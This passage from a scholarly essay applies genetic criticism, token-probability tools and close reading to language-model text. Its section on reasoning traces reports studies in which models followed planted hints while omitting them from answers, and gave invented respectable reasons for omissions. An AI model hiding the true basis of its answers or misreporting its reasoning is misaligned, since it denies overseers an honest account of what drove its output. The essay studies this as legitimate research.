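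Textual scholars have tested their tree-building programs by asking volunteers to copy a text by hand in a known order, then checking whether the programs could recover that order. Researchers could run a similar test with small open models by training them on known mixtures of text from two or three teacher models, then asking someone who doesn't know the mixtures to identify the teachers from the outputs. This would show how much of a teacher's text a student model needs before the student's style changes, and whether Delta can detect a second teacher.

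## Drafts, alternative versions and reasoning traces

A genetic critic uses an author's notes and drafts, called the avant-texte, to find out how the author wrote a work, whereas an editor drawing a family tree compares finished copies of it. *Models for genetic criticism* (2024) calls the critic's task an inverse problem, because the critic can see only the finished work and the surviving papers and has to work back to the process that produced them. Different processes could have left the same papers, so the critic proposes an account of how the author worked and adjusts it to fit the evidence.

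What scholars can learn from drafts depends on what the author kept. Bekius and Van Hulle's *The twenty-first century* examines four recent writers, each with more detailed records than the last. In a notebook for *Atonement*, Ian McEwan considered having one of the heroines tell the story at the age of 88, then added "but she's dead!" The Flemish author Bart Moeyaert saved a new file every day or two while retelling the story of Paradise. In early March 2010, with God as narrator, the snake and the apple became more prominent from one file to the next. On 10 March a man replaced God as narrator, and the snake and the apple disappeared, leaving only an apple pie. The files show when Moeyaert gave up God's point of view, but not what happened between saves.

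Keystroke logging can reveal steps in the writing process that saved drafts don't show. A program called Inputlog runs in the background while someone uses a word processor and records the time of every key press and mouse movement. The Flemish writer David Troch used it in 2020 while writing a story. In the second paragraph of the story, people once winked at each other and shared cigarettes, and in the tenth, the narrator's partner, Evelina, once offered him a cigarette. Troch made the link between these passages explicit on 27 August. But the log shows that on 19 August he added Evelina's name to a sentence about buying cigarettes, then immediately returned to the second paragraph and added the wink and the shared cigarette. He had apparently connected the passages eight days before the drafts showed the link.

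The log dates each action, but it doesn't show when or why the writer had the idea behind it. Bekius and Van Hulle point out that Troch, for example, may have added the cigarette only because smoking belonged to the past he was describing.

### What could count as a model's drafts

A standard language model writes one token after another and can't go back to change them. Its answer is therefore a complete record of the order of writing, like a keystroke log with no deletions. Genetic critics mostly work with deletions and substitutions, so they have to look for them outside the answer.

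One exception is a model working as an agent, which may edit the same file many times. If someone saves each version, they form a series of drafts in the ordinary sense. *Reviser* (2026) introduces another exception, a model that writes and edits by moving a cursor, so its list of actions would resemble Troch's log. The paper warns that such a model could paraphrase a text to hide its origin, and encourages researchers to track edits.

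For most answers, a researcher can start with the prompt and the earlier conversation. A French study day announced on Fabula, a website for literary research, raised the question of whether prompts could stand in for the circumstances in which a person writes, such as the genre and the expected reader. They can to some extent, but a prompt, like a letter commissioning an article, records what someone asked for and little about how the writer did the work. The available prompt may also omit the company's hidden instructions.

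Prompts are more revealing when a person and a model write something together. Lindberg and Godhe's *Att dikta med data* (2026) uses records of the process to study three Swedish projects. In a collection of short stories, most of the creative decisions came in the exchange of prompts and responses. In a poetry collection, they came earlier, while people were repeatedly adjusting the model. A critic who had only the prompts for the poems would have missed the main stage of composition. Citton's *L'atomisation du montage par les GPT* (2025) examines how the artist Grégory Chatonsky composed the book *Internes* with a model.

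These studies are about human authors who used a model. Almost nobody has applied genetic criticism to text that a model wrote by itself, in English or in French. In the nearest French project, *Modélisation graphique multi-vues de processus d'écriture* (2026), Ammari, Bellot and Leblay instead propose using Proust's drafts and modern keystroke logs to teach a writing assistant how particular authors revise. They argue that language models learn little about revision because they are trained on finished texts. Their system is still a plan, without results. The discussion of models' avant-textes below therefore applies literary scholars' method to computer scientists' evidence.

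A model generates each answer to a prompt separately, whereas an author writes a second draft with the first in view. Multiple answers to the same prompt are easy to collect and resemble alternative versions of a text, but none descends from another, so a textual critic has no order to reconstruct. They are more useful to a stylometrist looking for traits.

Saved copies of a model from different stages of its training do have an order, but they are drafts of the model rather than of any text it wrote. A researcher could give each copy the same prompts to find out when a habit, such as the goblins in OpenAI's models, first appeared. The research group EleutherAI published saved copies of its Pythia models for studies of this general kind, but commercial developers rarely release theirs.

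### Token probabilities in LLMbench

A model's token probabilities show what else it could have written at each point. Berry's *LLMbench* (April 2026) describes an open-source browser tool that displays these probabilities for humanities scholars, who otherwise tend to read a model's answer as though it were fixed.

The user enters one prompt, and the tool displays two models' answers side by side. Berry asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now several generations old, about Italo Calvino's essay "Cybernetics and Ghosts" and its relevance to AI. A button marked "Probs" sends the prompt again and requests the probabilities. The probabilities therefore belong to a new answer, and anyone studying the first one needs to check that the wording is the same.

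LLMbench leaves tokens with a probability above about 70% uncoloured and shades the others from yellow to red. Clicking on a token shows the most likely alternatives. In one example, Gemini's 26th token had a probability of only 11.76%, compared with 49.27% for GPT-4o's.

Berry also reports the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the model spread its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

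Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Gemini's 2.315 bits at position 26 is equivalent to a choice among about five equally likely tokens, and GPT-4o's 1.567 bits to a choice among about three.

Berry infers that several alternatives were nearly as probable as the token Gemini chose, which had a probability of 11.76%. The tool gives an entropy of 2.315 bits. If that figure covers all the alternatives, the most likely token had a probability of at least 20%, so the random draw landed on a less likely one.

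A finished text does not contain the model's word probabilities, and estimating them by repeated sampling is slow. To estimate an 11.76% chance with a typical error of three percentage points, a researcher would need about 115 fresh draws from the same point in the answer. Reading the probabilities directly could therefore be an efficient way to measure a trait, such as a model's tendency to use a particular word after a particular phrase.

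But alternative tokens differ from words crossed out in a manuscript. McEwan wrote down an idea, looked at it and rejected it, whereas the model's other tokens were just not picked in a random draw. A low probability also doesn't show that the choice mattered, since the alternatives might be synonyms that would have led to the same sentence. To find out, a researcher would have to insert an alternative and have the model continue from there many times.

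Comparing positions is also risky. In another of Berry's runs with the same prompt, the token at Gemini's position 26 had a probability of 1.63%. Different words came before it, so "position 26" is not a fixed place like line 26 of a poem. LLMbench also counts 281 positions at which the two models' tokens differed. GPT-4o's answer was only 287 tokens long in the run that Berry illustrates, so nearly every position counted as a difference. One extra word near the start shifts the position of every later word, and the two models divide words into tokens differently. Textual critics line up matching passages before they count variants to avoid this problem.

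Berry then used the tool to repeat the prompt and try slightly different versions of it. The table gives the percentage of words the answers shared.

| Answers compared | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Gemini, identical prompt, average over five runs | 42.4% |
| Gemini, original prompt and one with "step by step" added | 41% |
| Gemini, original prompt and the same request as a question | 38% |
| Gemini, original prompt and one with "please" added | 35% |
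| Gemini, original prompt and one with a full stop added | 33% |
| Gemini and GPT-4o, identical prompt | 37.1% |

Gemini's answer changed more when the prompt gained a full stop than when it included a request to proceed step by step, but probably by chance. Each altered prompt has only one answer in this comparison, and even identical prompts produced answers with less than half their words in common. Measuring the effect of a full stop would require many answers to the prompt with and without it.

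The comparison between models is hard to interpret because LLMbench calculates overlap in two ways, and Berry doesn't say which one produced the 42.4% for Gemini's repeated runs. Gemini's answer had 121 words that GPT-4o's lacked, GPT-4o's had 99 that Gemini's lacked, and they shared 65. The first formula divides the shared words by all the distinct words in either answer, which gives 65 out of 285, or 22.8%. The second gives the shared words double weight, which produces the 37.1% in the table. Berry takes the lower figure as evidence that the models use largely different vocabularies. If the 42.4% came from the first formula, Gemini's answers resembled one another almost twice as much as they resembled GPT-4o's. If it came from the second, they resembled one another only slightly more, and the example would be weak evidence of any difference between the models.

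A single prompt can show that a particular wording wasn't inevitable, but it can't establish a trait, which has to recur across prompts. Berry presents the Calvino comparison as a demonstration of the tool. The method also requires token probabilities, which Berry says are available from Google's and OpenAI's models and some open ones, but not from most other models on the service LLMbench recommends.

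### Whether a reasoning trace is a draft

Many current models write a reasoning trace, sometimes hundreds of steps long, before they answer. Of everything a model produces, the trace looks most like an author's papers, because it includes false starts and second thoughts. It is usually closer to a notebook such as McEwan's than to a first draft of the answer, but genetic critics use both notebooks and drafts.

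The case for calling a reasoning trace a draft is that it comes before the answer, influences it, and records what the model considered along the way. An explanation has to meet a higher standard. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the steps in the trace help to cause the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on them, and that the account is sound and leaves out no critical cause. Genetic critics don't expect this of a writer's notebook. They assume from the start that the record has gaps, so a trace could fail as an explanation and still be useful to them.

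#### The trace comes first

The model generates the trace before the answer, but it may have settled on the answer before the trace reaches it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the model's activations. In "forced answering", they cut the trace short and made the model choose an option at once. They also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether the trace so far had arrived at an answer.

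On MMLU, a test that relies mainly on recalling facts, the probe and forced answering often identified the final answer near the start of the trace, long before the reader could. On harder graduate-level science questions, all three methods began close to chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two results were closer, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on the science questions.

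They call the traces on easy questions "performative", which may be too strong, since a person who suspects the answer immediately and then checks it isn't putting on a show. Similarly, an author's drafts are still drafts even if the author knew the ending before writing the first page. Some moments in the traces did correspond to changes inside the model. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the predicted answer. But the results were inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same point in the trace, so a critic can't assume that every "wait" marks the moment when the model's answer changed.

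Other evidence of early decisions comes from experiments with hints, pieces of information planted in the prompt to push the model towards an answer. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written any of its trace, the probes did as well as another model that read the whole trace.

#### The trace influences the answer

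Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the second premise by adding their own words to traces. They asked three open models for lists that nearly always included one predictable item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a reason to leave that item out. One mild reason was that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name. An extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans.

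| Model | Lists with the expected item, no insertion | After a mild reason | After an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The experiment shows that words in a trace can change the answer. But the inserted words amounted to an order to omit something, which is much more direct than an ordinary reasoning step, so the experiment doesn't show how much a typical trace affects the answer.

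Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured ordinary steps. They took a finished trace and had the model continue from just before a given step 50 times, then from just after it another 50 times. If $V$ is the share of the first set that ended in the model's original answer, and $Q$ is the share of the second, then the step's effect is

$$A = Q - V$$

A step's effect is worth measuring because steps that look similar can have different effects. In a geometry problem, two steps began with "Alternatively" and raised the possibility of a mistake. The first made no difference to the chance of reaching the model's original answer, but the second led to the discovery of a wrong sign in one point's coordinates and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

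Such turning points were rare. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were confident that it had changed the chance by more than 0.1. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, solved mathematics problems without its "thinking" mode, about 2% of its steps qualified, and the share was lower with thinking switched on. Traces for easy problems often had no consequential steps, while traces for hard competition problems almost always had at least one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which planted errors in traces, similarly found that a trace's causal role depends on the difficulty of the task.

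A step can score zero even if the answer depends on it, for example when the model would have carried out the same calculation in any case, so all the continuations include it. The measure identifies places where the reasoning could have gone another way. Genetic critics look for much the same thing when they ask where Kafka decided to change the "I" of *The Castle* to "K."

#### The trace records what the model considered

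A reasoning trace is incomplete in an important way if it omits something the model's answer depends on. To test for such omissions, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions with hints and checked whether the traces mentioned the hints (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). The traces often left out hints that had determined the answer, though later papers summarise the result differently. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gives acknowledgement rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* puts the rate below 20%.

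Young ran a larger test on 12 open models, using 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The models followed the hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases. For each case, Young searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
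| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Answers omitted the hint in about two-thirds of cases, but traces omitted it in only about one in eight. This is the best evidence that traces are worth studying for critics, because they contain material missing from the finished text. The most extreme gap was in GPT-OSS 120B, where hint-related words appeared in 93% of traces and no answers. The type of hint also mattered. Models usually cited the professor in their answers, but often mentioned leaked or unauthorised information only in the trace.

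Young's method probably overstates how often the traces acknowledge a hint's influence. It counts any appearance of words such as "professor", "pattern" or "source", so a trace that mentioned the professor's opinion only to dismiss it would still qualify. It could also miss a paraphrase. *Lie to Me* (2026), which seems to analyse the same responses, shows how much the rate depends on the scoring procedure. One procedure classified 82.6% of the traces as faithful and another 69.7%, with the largest disagreements over hints that appealed to authority or to the model's previous answers. The evidence that traces reveal far more than answers do is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

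Young suggests that the gap between trace and answer comes from training. When developers reward only a correct final answer, nothing encourages the model to include everything from its trace in that answer. This explanation doesn't require any intention to deceive, but Young's data don't test it.

Asking a model afterwards to explain its answer is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning trace. Hao and colleagues followed up their altered lists by asking the models why a name such as Einstein's was missing. When the inserted reason was extreme, Qwen3-8B gave it 1.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1% and Qwen3-235B 17.9%. When it was mild, the figures were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. The models mostly offered more respectable reasons instead, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. Since the researchers had written the inserted reasons themselves, this isn't quite a test of whether models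 report their own reasoning. There is a similar problem with human authors. In *Metaphors for the writing process*, Van Hulle points out that writers' descriptions of how they work are partly self-portraits, and their drafts don't always support them.

#### Whether a reader can find the turning points

Du and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of a trace gives a critic little help in deciding which parts mattered. They asked four language models to pick out the steps that resampling had identified as consequential. All four did poorly, so the researchers trained versions of them on examples and then looked at the 0.5% of steps that each trained model rated most important.

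When the small model had answered a problem wrongly, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, about as many as measurement noise allowed. When it had answered correctly, only 8% to 16% were, although a perfect reader could have reached about 72%. The higher figure for wrong answers may be misleading, because the consequential step in those cases was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot.

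These readers were language models judging a small model's mathematics, so human critics reading a trace for an essay or a poem might do better. But they would face the problem that Bekius and Van Hulle describe with Troch's cigarette, where the record shows the order of events but not the reason for them. Critics can test their interpretations of a model's trace by resampling, which they can't do with Kafka or Troch. If an interpretation depends on one sentence in the trace, they can remove the sentence, have the model continue 50 times and see whether the answer changes.

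#### Traces that outsiders cannot see

That kind of test requires the full trace and permission to restart the model partway through it, which usually means using an open model. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their traces were not public. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which surveyed providers in March 2026, found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed raw traces in their apps and supplied them to developers. Anthropic's app showed a summary of Claude Opus 4's trace, though the survey lists the raw version as available to developers. Providers may have changed their policies since.

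A summary of a reasoning trace is a poor basis for genetic criticism because it is a new text about the trace. It can leave out false starts and the passing mention of a hint, and its wording may come from a different model. Summarising also removes much of the evidence of which model wrote a text, as Sun and colleagues found with chatbots' answers.

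## Close reading, rhetoric and semiotics

When a company publishes only a model's answers, or a summary of its reasoning, outsiders have to work from the finished text, as literary critics have long done.

Some scholars have used semiotics and literary theory to ask what model text is, and especially whether it means anything. Others have read essays and stories by particular models and described what they found. Only these readings can reveal the traits of a particular model, because a theory about all model text doesn't distinguish one model's writing from another's.

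### Saussure and Peirce on signs

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure described a sign as a form (the signifier) paired with a concept (the signified). A word gets its value from its differences from other words. English speakers call the animal "sheep" and its meat "mutton", but French speakers use "mouton" for both, so "sheep" and "mouton" have different values even when they refer to the same animal.

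The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided the sign into three parts: the sign itself, the object it stands for, and the interpretant, which is the effect the sign has on whoever interprets it. When a walker sees smoke and thinks of fire, the smoke is the sign, the fire is its object, and the thought is the interpretant. That thought can lead to a new sign if the walker shouts a warning.

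If Saussure was right, a model could in principle learn what words mean from text alone, since text records how people use each word differently from the others. Peirce's account also raises the questions of what connects the model's words to the world and who interprets them. A model might invent a weather forecast that happens to match a real one word for word, but only the real one would be connected to the weather. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) prefers Peirce's account because it includes this connection to the world, and because Saussure's theory leaves out differences between interpreters.

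### Theories of model text

*Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (Vromen, 2024) begins with Saussure and word2vec, an older program that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. "Tea" and "coffee" get similar lists because people use them in similar sentences, and the program has no other information about either drink. Vromen then turns to the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who criticised Saussure and treated meaning as never fully fixed. In Vromen's view, language models are models of writing in Derrida's sense, not of human minds, and choosing one token after another reflects the way meaning keeps shifting.

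Picca (2025), in *Not Minds, but Signs*, also argues against treating models as minds. Picca would rather study how models recombine linguistic forms and put them into new contexts, and how this changes the way people read and write. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) suggests that people can understand text with no mind behind it because the model reuses patterns of meaning that people have built up over centuries.

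*Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (Farrell, 2025) is a sympathetic review of Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*. Models learn only how words relate to other words, yet they produce recognisable language, including new combinations. Weatherby concludes that language can generate text without an intention behind it or a connection to the world, and that theories of meaning should stop treating reference to the world as fundamental. He accepts that a model can write poetry, but says only a person can write a poem, because a poem needs an intention.

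*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models respond to relations between words but denies that this amounts to meaning. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France can connect the word "Paris" to the city, whereas a model stays in a "quoted environment" where it has only the word. Thibault and Allois report a similar view from Duncker, who in 2020 called chatbots' output "unsigns" because the machine doesn't interpret it as signs. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) observes that such arguments are easy to construct, because theorists commonly divide the study of signs into syntax, semantics and pragmatics (roughly form, meaning and use), and a critic only has to argue that models lack one of the three.

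Cayley, who makes literary art with computers, denies in *Literature* that model output is language and calls it "orthotext", meaning text reduced to standard spellings and symbols that a computer can process. Language, in Cayley's view, also includes voice and much that readers hear in a text without seeing it on the page. Cayley's example is Russell Hoban's novel *Riddley Walker* (1980), set long after a catastrophe and written in a broken-down English in which "equations and locations" becomes "E qwations and the low cations". Human readers enjoy such puns, but Cayley expects models to drift back to standard text even when someone pushes them not to.

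The main disagreement is over whether meaning requires contact with the world. Reading more model text won't settle it, because both sides already accept that the text is fluent. Close reading is still useful without an answer. If a model keeps ending its stories with a proverb, that is evidence about the model whether or not the model means anything by it.

Some of these theorists also make claims that researchers could test. Cayley calls the answer about *Riddley Walker* intuitively obvious and doesn't test it, but researchers could ask several models to continue a page of the novel and count the non-standard spellings and new puns. If the models did well, Cayley's prediction would be wrong, but that wouldn't refute the argument that language is more than text.

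Weatherby noticed that a model kept attributing the view that mathematics is "socially constructed" to a colleague's book, though the colleague doesn't hold that view. He guesses that the phrase is common in writing about mathematics and critical theory by both scholars and far-right conspiracy theorists. Researchers could check this guess by searching the training data of an open model.

### Computational hermeneutics

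Kommers and colleagues focus more on how to judge model text than on what it is. In a proposal from April 2026, they name three challenges for any interpreter. "Situatedness" means that meaning depends on context, so reading *Huckleberry Finn* today is a different experience than it was for its first American readers. "Plurality" means that several interpretations can be valid at once, because communities have different values. "Ambiguity" means that interpretations conflict, and that removing the conflict can do harm, since resolving all of a poem's ambiguities would take away much of its richness.

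They argue that model evaluators should repeat and revise their benchmarks instead of running them once, involve people as well as machines, and measure the cultural context as well as the output. To evaluate condolence letters, for instance, a developer might ask bereaved people from several communities to judge letters written for their own circumstances, then revise the questions based on their answers.

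Kommers and colleagues also argue that models interpret. They compare self-attention, which relates each token to the others, to the hermeneutic circle, and they treat the spread of probability over possible next tokens as a kind of ambiguity. The second comparison is weak. A model can give "big" and "large" equal probability where either word would leave the meaning of the sentence unchanged, and critics can disagree about what a sentence means even if every token in it was nearly certain.

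Close reading can still be used to detect traits when a text supports more than one reading, because most readings combine several sorts of claim, and some of these can be checked. For example, readers can check whether a story ends by stating its moral, even if they disagree about whether the ending is sentimental.

### Rhetorical figures in essays and stories

Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2026), in *An Ethical and Rhetorical Framework to Analyze LLM-generated Texts*, counted figures of speech in ten essays and fifteen short stories. ChatGPT wrote the essays in April 2025, five on robot care for the elderly and five on the four-day working week. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote five stories of about 500 words. The table gives some of the counts.

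| Figure | Meaning | Ten essays | Fifteen stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | A list | 57 | 7 |
| Antithesis | A contrast between opposites | 49 | 9 |
| Climax | Items in rising order | 45 | 1 |
| Excusatio | A reply to an expected objection | 18 | 0 |
| Sententia | A maxim or moral | 12 | 11 |
| Metaphor | One thing described as another | 11 | 119 |
| Simile | An explicit comparison | 0 | 54 |

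Many of the lists in the essays had three items, and most essays followed the same six-paragraph plan. The researchers' most interesting observation is that the essays often answered a criticism by repeating what had prompted it. Counting words would not reveal this, because a reader has to follow the argument to notice it. In the stories, the researchers found many metaphors but few that meant much, and they thought the maxims spelled out what good fiction leaves open.

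They then added up the figures under ten functions, such as emphasis and explanation, and concluded that the essays relied too heavily on emphasis. That result depends partly on their scoring, which linked emphasis to 16 of the 32 figures on their list and the "apologetic" function to only five, so emphasis would tend to score higher in almost any text. The scoring also affects the stories' high total for explanation. The researchers attribute that total mainly to similes, but they also counted every metaphor as explanatory, and metaphors contributed 119 of the 200 points. They counted the same metaphors towards ambiguity, which helps explain why explanation and ambiguity had almost equal scores despite being nearly opposite functions.

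Two of the researchers chose to identify the figures together and reach agreement through discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. Citing the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer and the critic Stanley Fish, they argue that an interpretation gets its authority from trained judgment and from a community of experts who can hold the interpreter to account. They also reject using models as judges, because machines would then be assessing machines with no person responsible for the verdict.

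Expert judgment may well be the right way to decide whether a metaphor is empty. But showing that a rhetorical figure is unusually common in models' writing requires a comparison with human texts, and the researchers didn't code any. Newspaper columnists, for example, also like lists of three. The published counts combine the stories of all three models, so they can't show whether a habit came from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

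The prompt may explain some of the maxims. It specified a plot with a conventional rise and fall, and characters based on the roles that the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp found in folktales, including a villain and a helper. A human writer given those instructions might also end with a moral.

### Literary criticism written by models

*Simulated Social Action* (Banting, 2025) had a better basis for comparison, because earlier studies had already described how human critics argue. In June 2025, Banting asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude to write a research article with an original argument about the novel *Anne of Green Gables*, then looked for the features those studies had found in published criticism.

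All three articles argued for a particular way of characterising some aspect of the novel, as critics usually do. Copilot even coined a term, "redemption by landscape", for how the novel uses nature. But Claude avoided the word "I", which literary critics often use, and divided its article into sections with headings such as "Literature Review" that are more typical of other disciplines. All three articles were shorter than 3,400 words, while published ones often have between 7,000 and 10,000.

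Banting concludes that the models successfully signal the genre but don't do what criticism does, which is respond to a particular novel and to particular books and articles by other critics. Banting found that the models' articles didn't respect these as distinct works. Banting began with part of this conclusion, stating in the introduction that models are incapable of interpretation and insight. But the claim about distinct works can be tested by checking whether a quotation appears in *Anne of Green Gables*, or whether a critic made the argument that a model attributes to them.

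The study includes only one article from each model, so it can't show whether Claude's headings are typical of the model. Banting could find out by generating another fifty articles. Tools such as LLMbench can also show how probable the word "I" was at each point where a critic might have used it.

### Narrative choices

*StoryScope* (2026), by Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, compares stories written by people with stories written by five models. According to Desai and colleagues' summary, the models' stories state their themes and morals more openly, while revelations in the human stories do more to change how a reader understands earlier scenes. This supports Raffini and colleagues' impression about morals and adds the comparison with human stories that their study lacked. *StoryScope* also found that different models make similar narrative choices, so a plainly stated moral may indicate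 that a model wrote a story, but not which model.

Desai and colleagues tested whether such choices can reveal a model's involvement when the wording is not its own. They used 50 stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, and had AI models judge separately who had come up with a text's ideas and who had written its prose. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 49 of the 50 stories, and the prose to a person in all of them. Pangram, a commercial detector trained to recognise AI prose, correctly classed the prose of 48 as human, but this result did not indicate that a model had supplied the ideas.

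This is some of the best evidence that a reader can find something that word counts miss. But the result depends heavily on the reader. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised the model's ideas in 36 of the 50 stories, Claude Opus 5.5 in 32 and Gemini 4 Argon in only 15. All the stories came from a single dataset, so the readers may have responded to something peculiar to it.

### Whether human readers can recognise model text

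Suvanto and colleagues asked 119 people to compare excerpts from detective novels with GPT-4.1's rewritten versions. Each person saw five pairs and had 90 seconds to say which excerpt in each pair came from the model. They were right in 297 of 595 cases, or 49.9%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. In an earlier, similar experiment, 19 readers were right 55% of the time.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, asked people to judge whether a human or a language model had written each of 300 non-fiction articles, and to explain their decisions. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong on only one article. People who rarely used these models did about as well as chance.

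Practice clearly matters, since it separated good readers from poor ones in the second experiment. But the two tasks were also very different. Russell and colleagues gave their readers whole articles, while Suvanto and colleagues gave theirs four to seven lines of fiction, and few of the latter group were native English speakers. More importantly, the rewritten excerpts kept the novelists' events and dialogue, so readers could not judge by the plot, the pacing or the ending. They had mostly word choice as evidence, and a classifier that counts words has a natural advantage there.

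The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well an experienced critic would do with a complete story. The practised readers who scored high only had to separate human writing from machine writing, so their result doesn't show that such readers can tell one model from another.

### Whether readers agree on their reasons

Two critics can reach the same verdict for different reasons, which matters if the aim is to describe a trait. Desai and colleagues measured this for AI readers judging whether a person or a model wrote a text. For each of about 2,850 documents, they compared the readers' explanations in pairs. Each explanation contained observations with quotations, an interpretation of each observation, and the factors that decided the verdict.

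Claude Opus 5.5 matched up the observations that made the same point. The researchers then calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if two readers name exactly the same points and 0 if they have none in common. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the sets of deciding factors that two readers name, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|D_A \cap D_B|}{|D_A| + |D_B|}$$

If one reader names two factors and the other names three, and one factor is common to both, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. In the table, "same interpretation" is the proportion of matched observations that both readers thought pointed the same way for the same reason.

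| Readers | Question | Same verdict | Same evidence (F1) | Same interpretation | Same deciding factors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Ideas | 98% | 0.85 | 68% | 0.56 |
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | Ideas | 98% | 0.92 | 76% | 0.64 |
| Argon and Sol | Ideas | 97% | 0.88 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sol | Prose | 97% | 0.76 | 84% | 0.63 |
| Opus 5.5 and Argon | Prose | 97% | 0.81 | 88% | 0.68 |
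| Argon and Sol | Prose | 96% | 0.74 | 84% | 0.64 |

The readers almost always agreed on the verdict but much less often on what had decided it. They mostly noticed the same things about the ideas but often interpreted them differently, whereas they noticed more varied things about the prose but usually agreed on what each one suggested. Human critics might recognise this pattern, since it is easier to agree that a story has a twist than to agree on what the twist reveals about its author.

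In four of the six rows, Opus 5.5 compared its own explanations with those of other models, which is not ideal. Two people checked a small sample of its work and mostly agreed with it. But they saw its groupings first, and people are more likely to accept a grouping they are shown than to arrive at it themselves.

Writing out the evidence seems to help a reader get the right answer. On texts where a model had written up a person's ideas, Sol's accuracy about the ideas rose from 84% to 95% when the prompt required structured reasoning with observations before the verdict. Its accuracy about the prose hardly changed.

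A useful procedure can still produce misleading reasons. In 9.5% of its explanations of wholly human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. To test whether dates influenced the verdicts, the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mentioned one. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on either question, about as many as when it reread the unchanged texts, which suggests that it rarely needed the dates to reach its verdicts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker reader, changed 30 of its verdicts on ideas, compared with 11 when it reread the unchanged texts.

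Critics could use the same method on their own readings. If a critic says a story's last line makes it sound as if a model wrote it, someone can delete the line and ask other readers, or the same critic some weeks later, to judge the story again.

### Turning a reading into a test

The claim about morals is a good candidate for a full test because it began as a critic's impression and already has some evidence behind it. Raffini and colleagues counted 11 maxims in 15 stories, *StoryScope* found that models state morals more openly than people do, and Desai and colleagues' AI readers often cited explicit morals as a sign of AI ideas. None of this links the habit to a particular model. But when the AI readers profiled each laboratory's writing, they mentioned aphorisms in GPT's stories and quiet endings in Claude's, which suggests the more specific prediction that GPT's stories will contain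 more maxims than Claude's.

A researcher first needs a definition of a maxim that other people can apply, such as any sentence in the narrator's voice that makes a general statement about life and would still make sense outside the story. "Grief is a house with many doors" would count, but "She knew she would miss the house" would not.

Two people who don't know who wrote each story then apply the rule separately, and the researcher checks whether they agree more often than chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

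$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of stories on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose that each finds a maxim in 40 of 100 stories and that they agree on 86. By chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%, so kappa is 0.34/0.48, about 0.71. That is reasonable agreement. A much lower figure would mean that the rule was too vague, and the researcher would have to rewrite it before counting anything.

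For the count itself, people and models should write from the same 100 prompts, without villains, helpers or other folktale roles that might invite a moral. These results are invented:

| Writer | Stories with a maxim, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT | 45 |
| Claude | 28 |
| Human writers | 20 |

GPT's lead over Claude is 17 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's lead over the human writers is 8 points, with a margin of about 12, and could easily be due to chance. Maxims would then be a possible trait of GPT, although the researcher would still have to compare GPT with Gemini and other models.

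The researcher should then repeat the count on new stories from different prompts, without changing the rule or the prediction. If GPT's lead disappeared in the new stories, the original impression might still fairly describe the first hundred stories, but it would not describe a trait of the model.

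## Authorship as evidence: forensic methods

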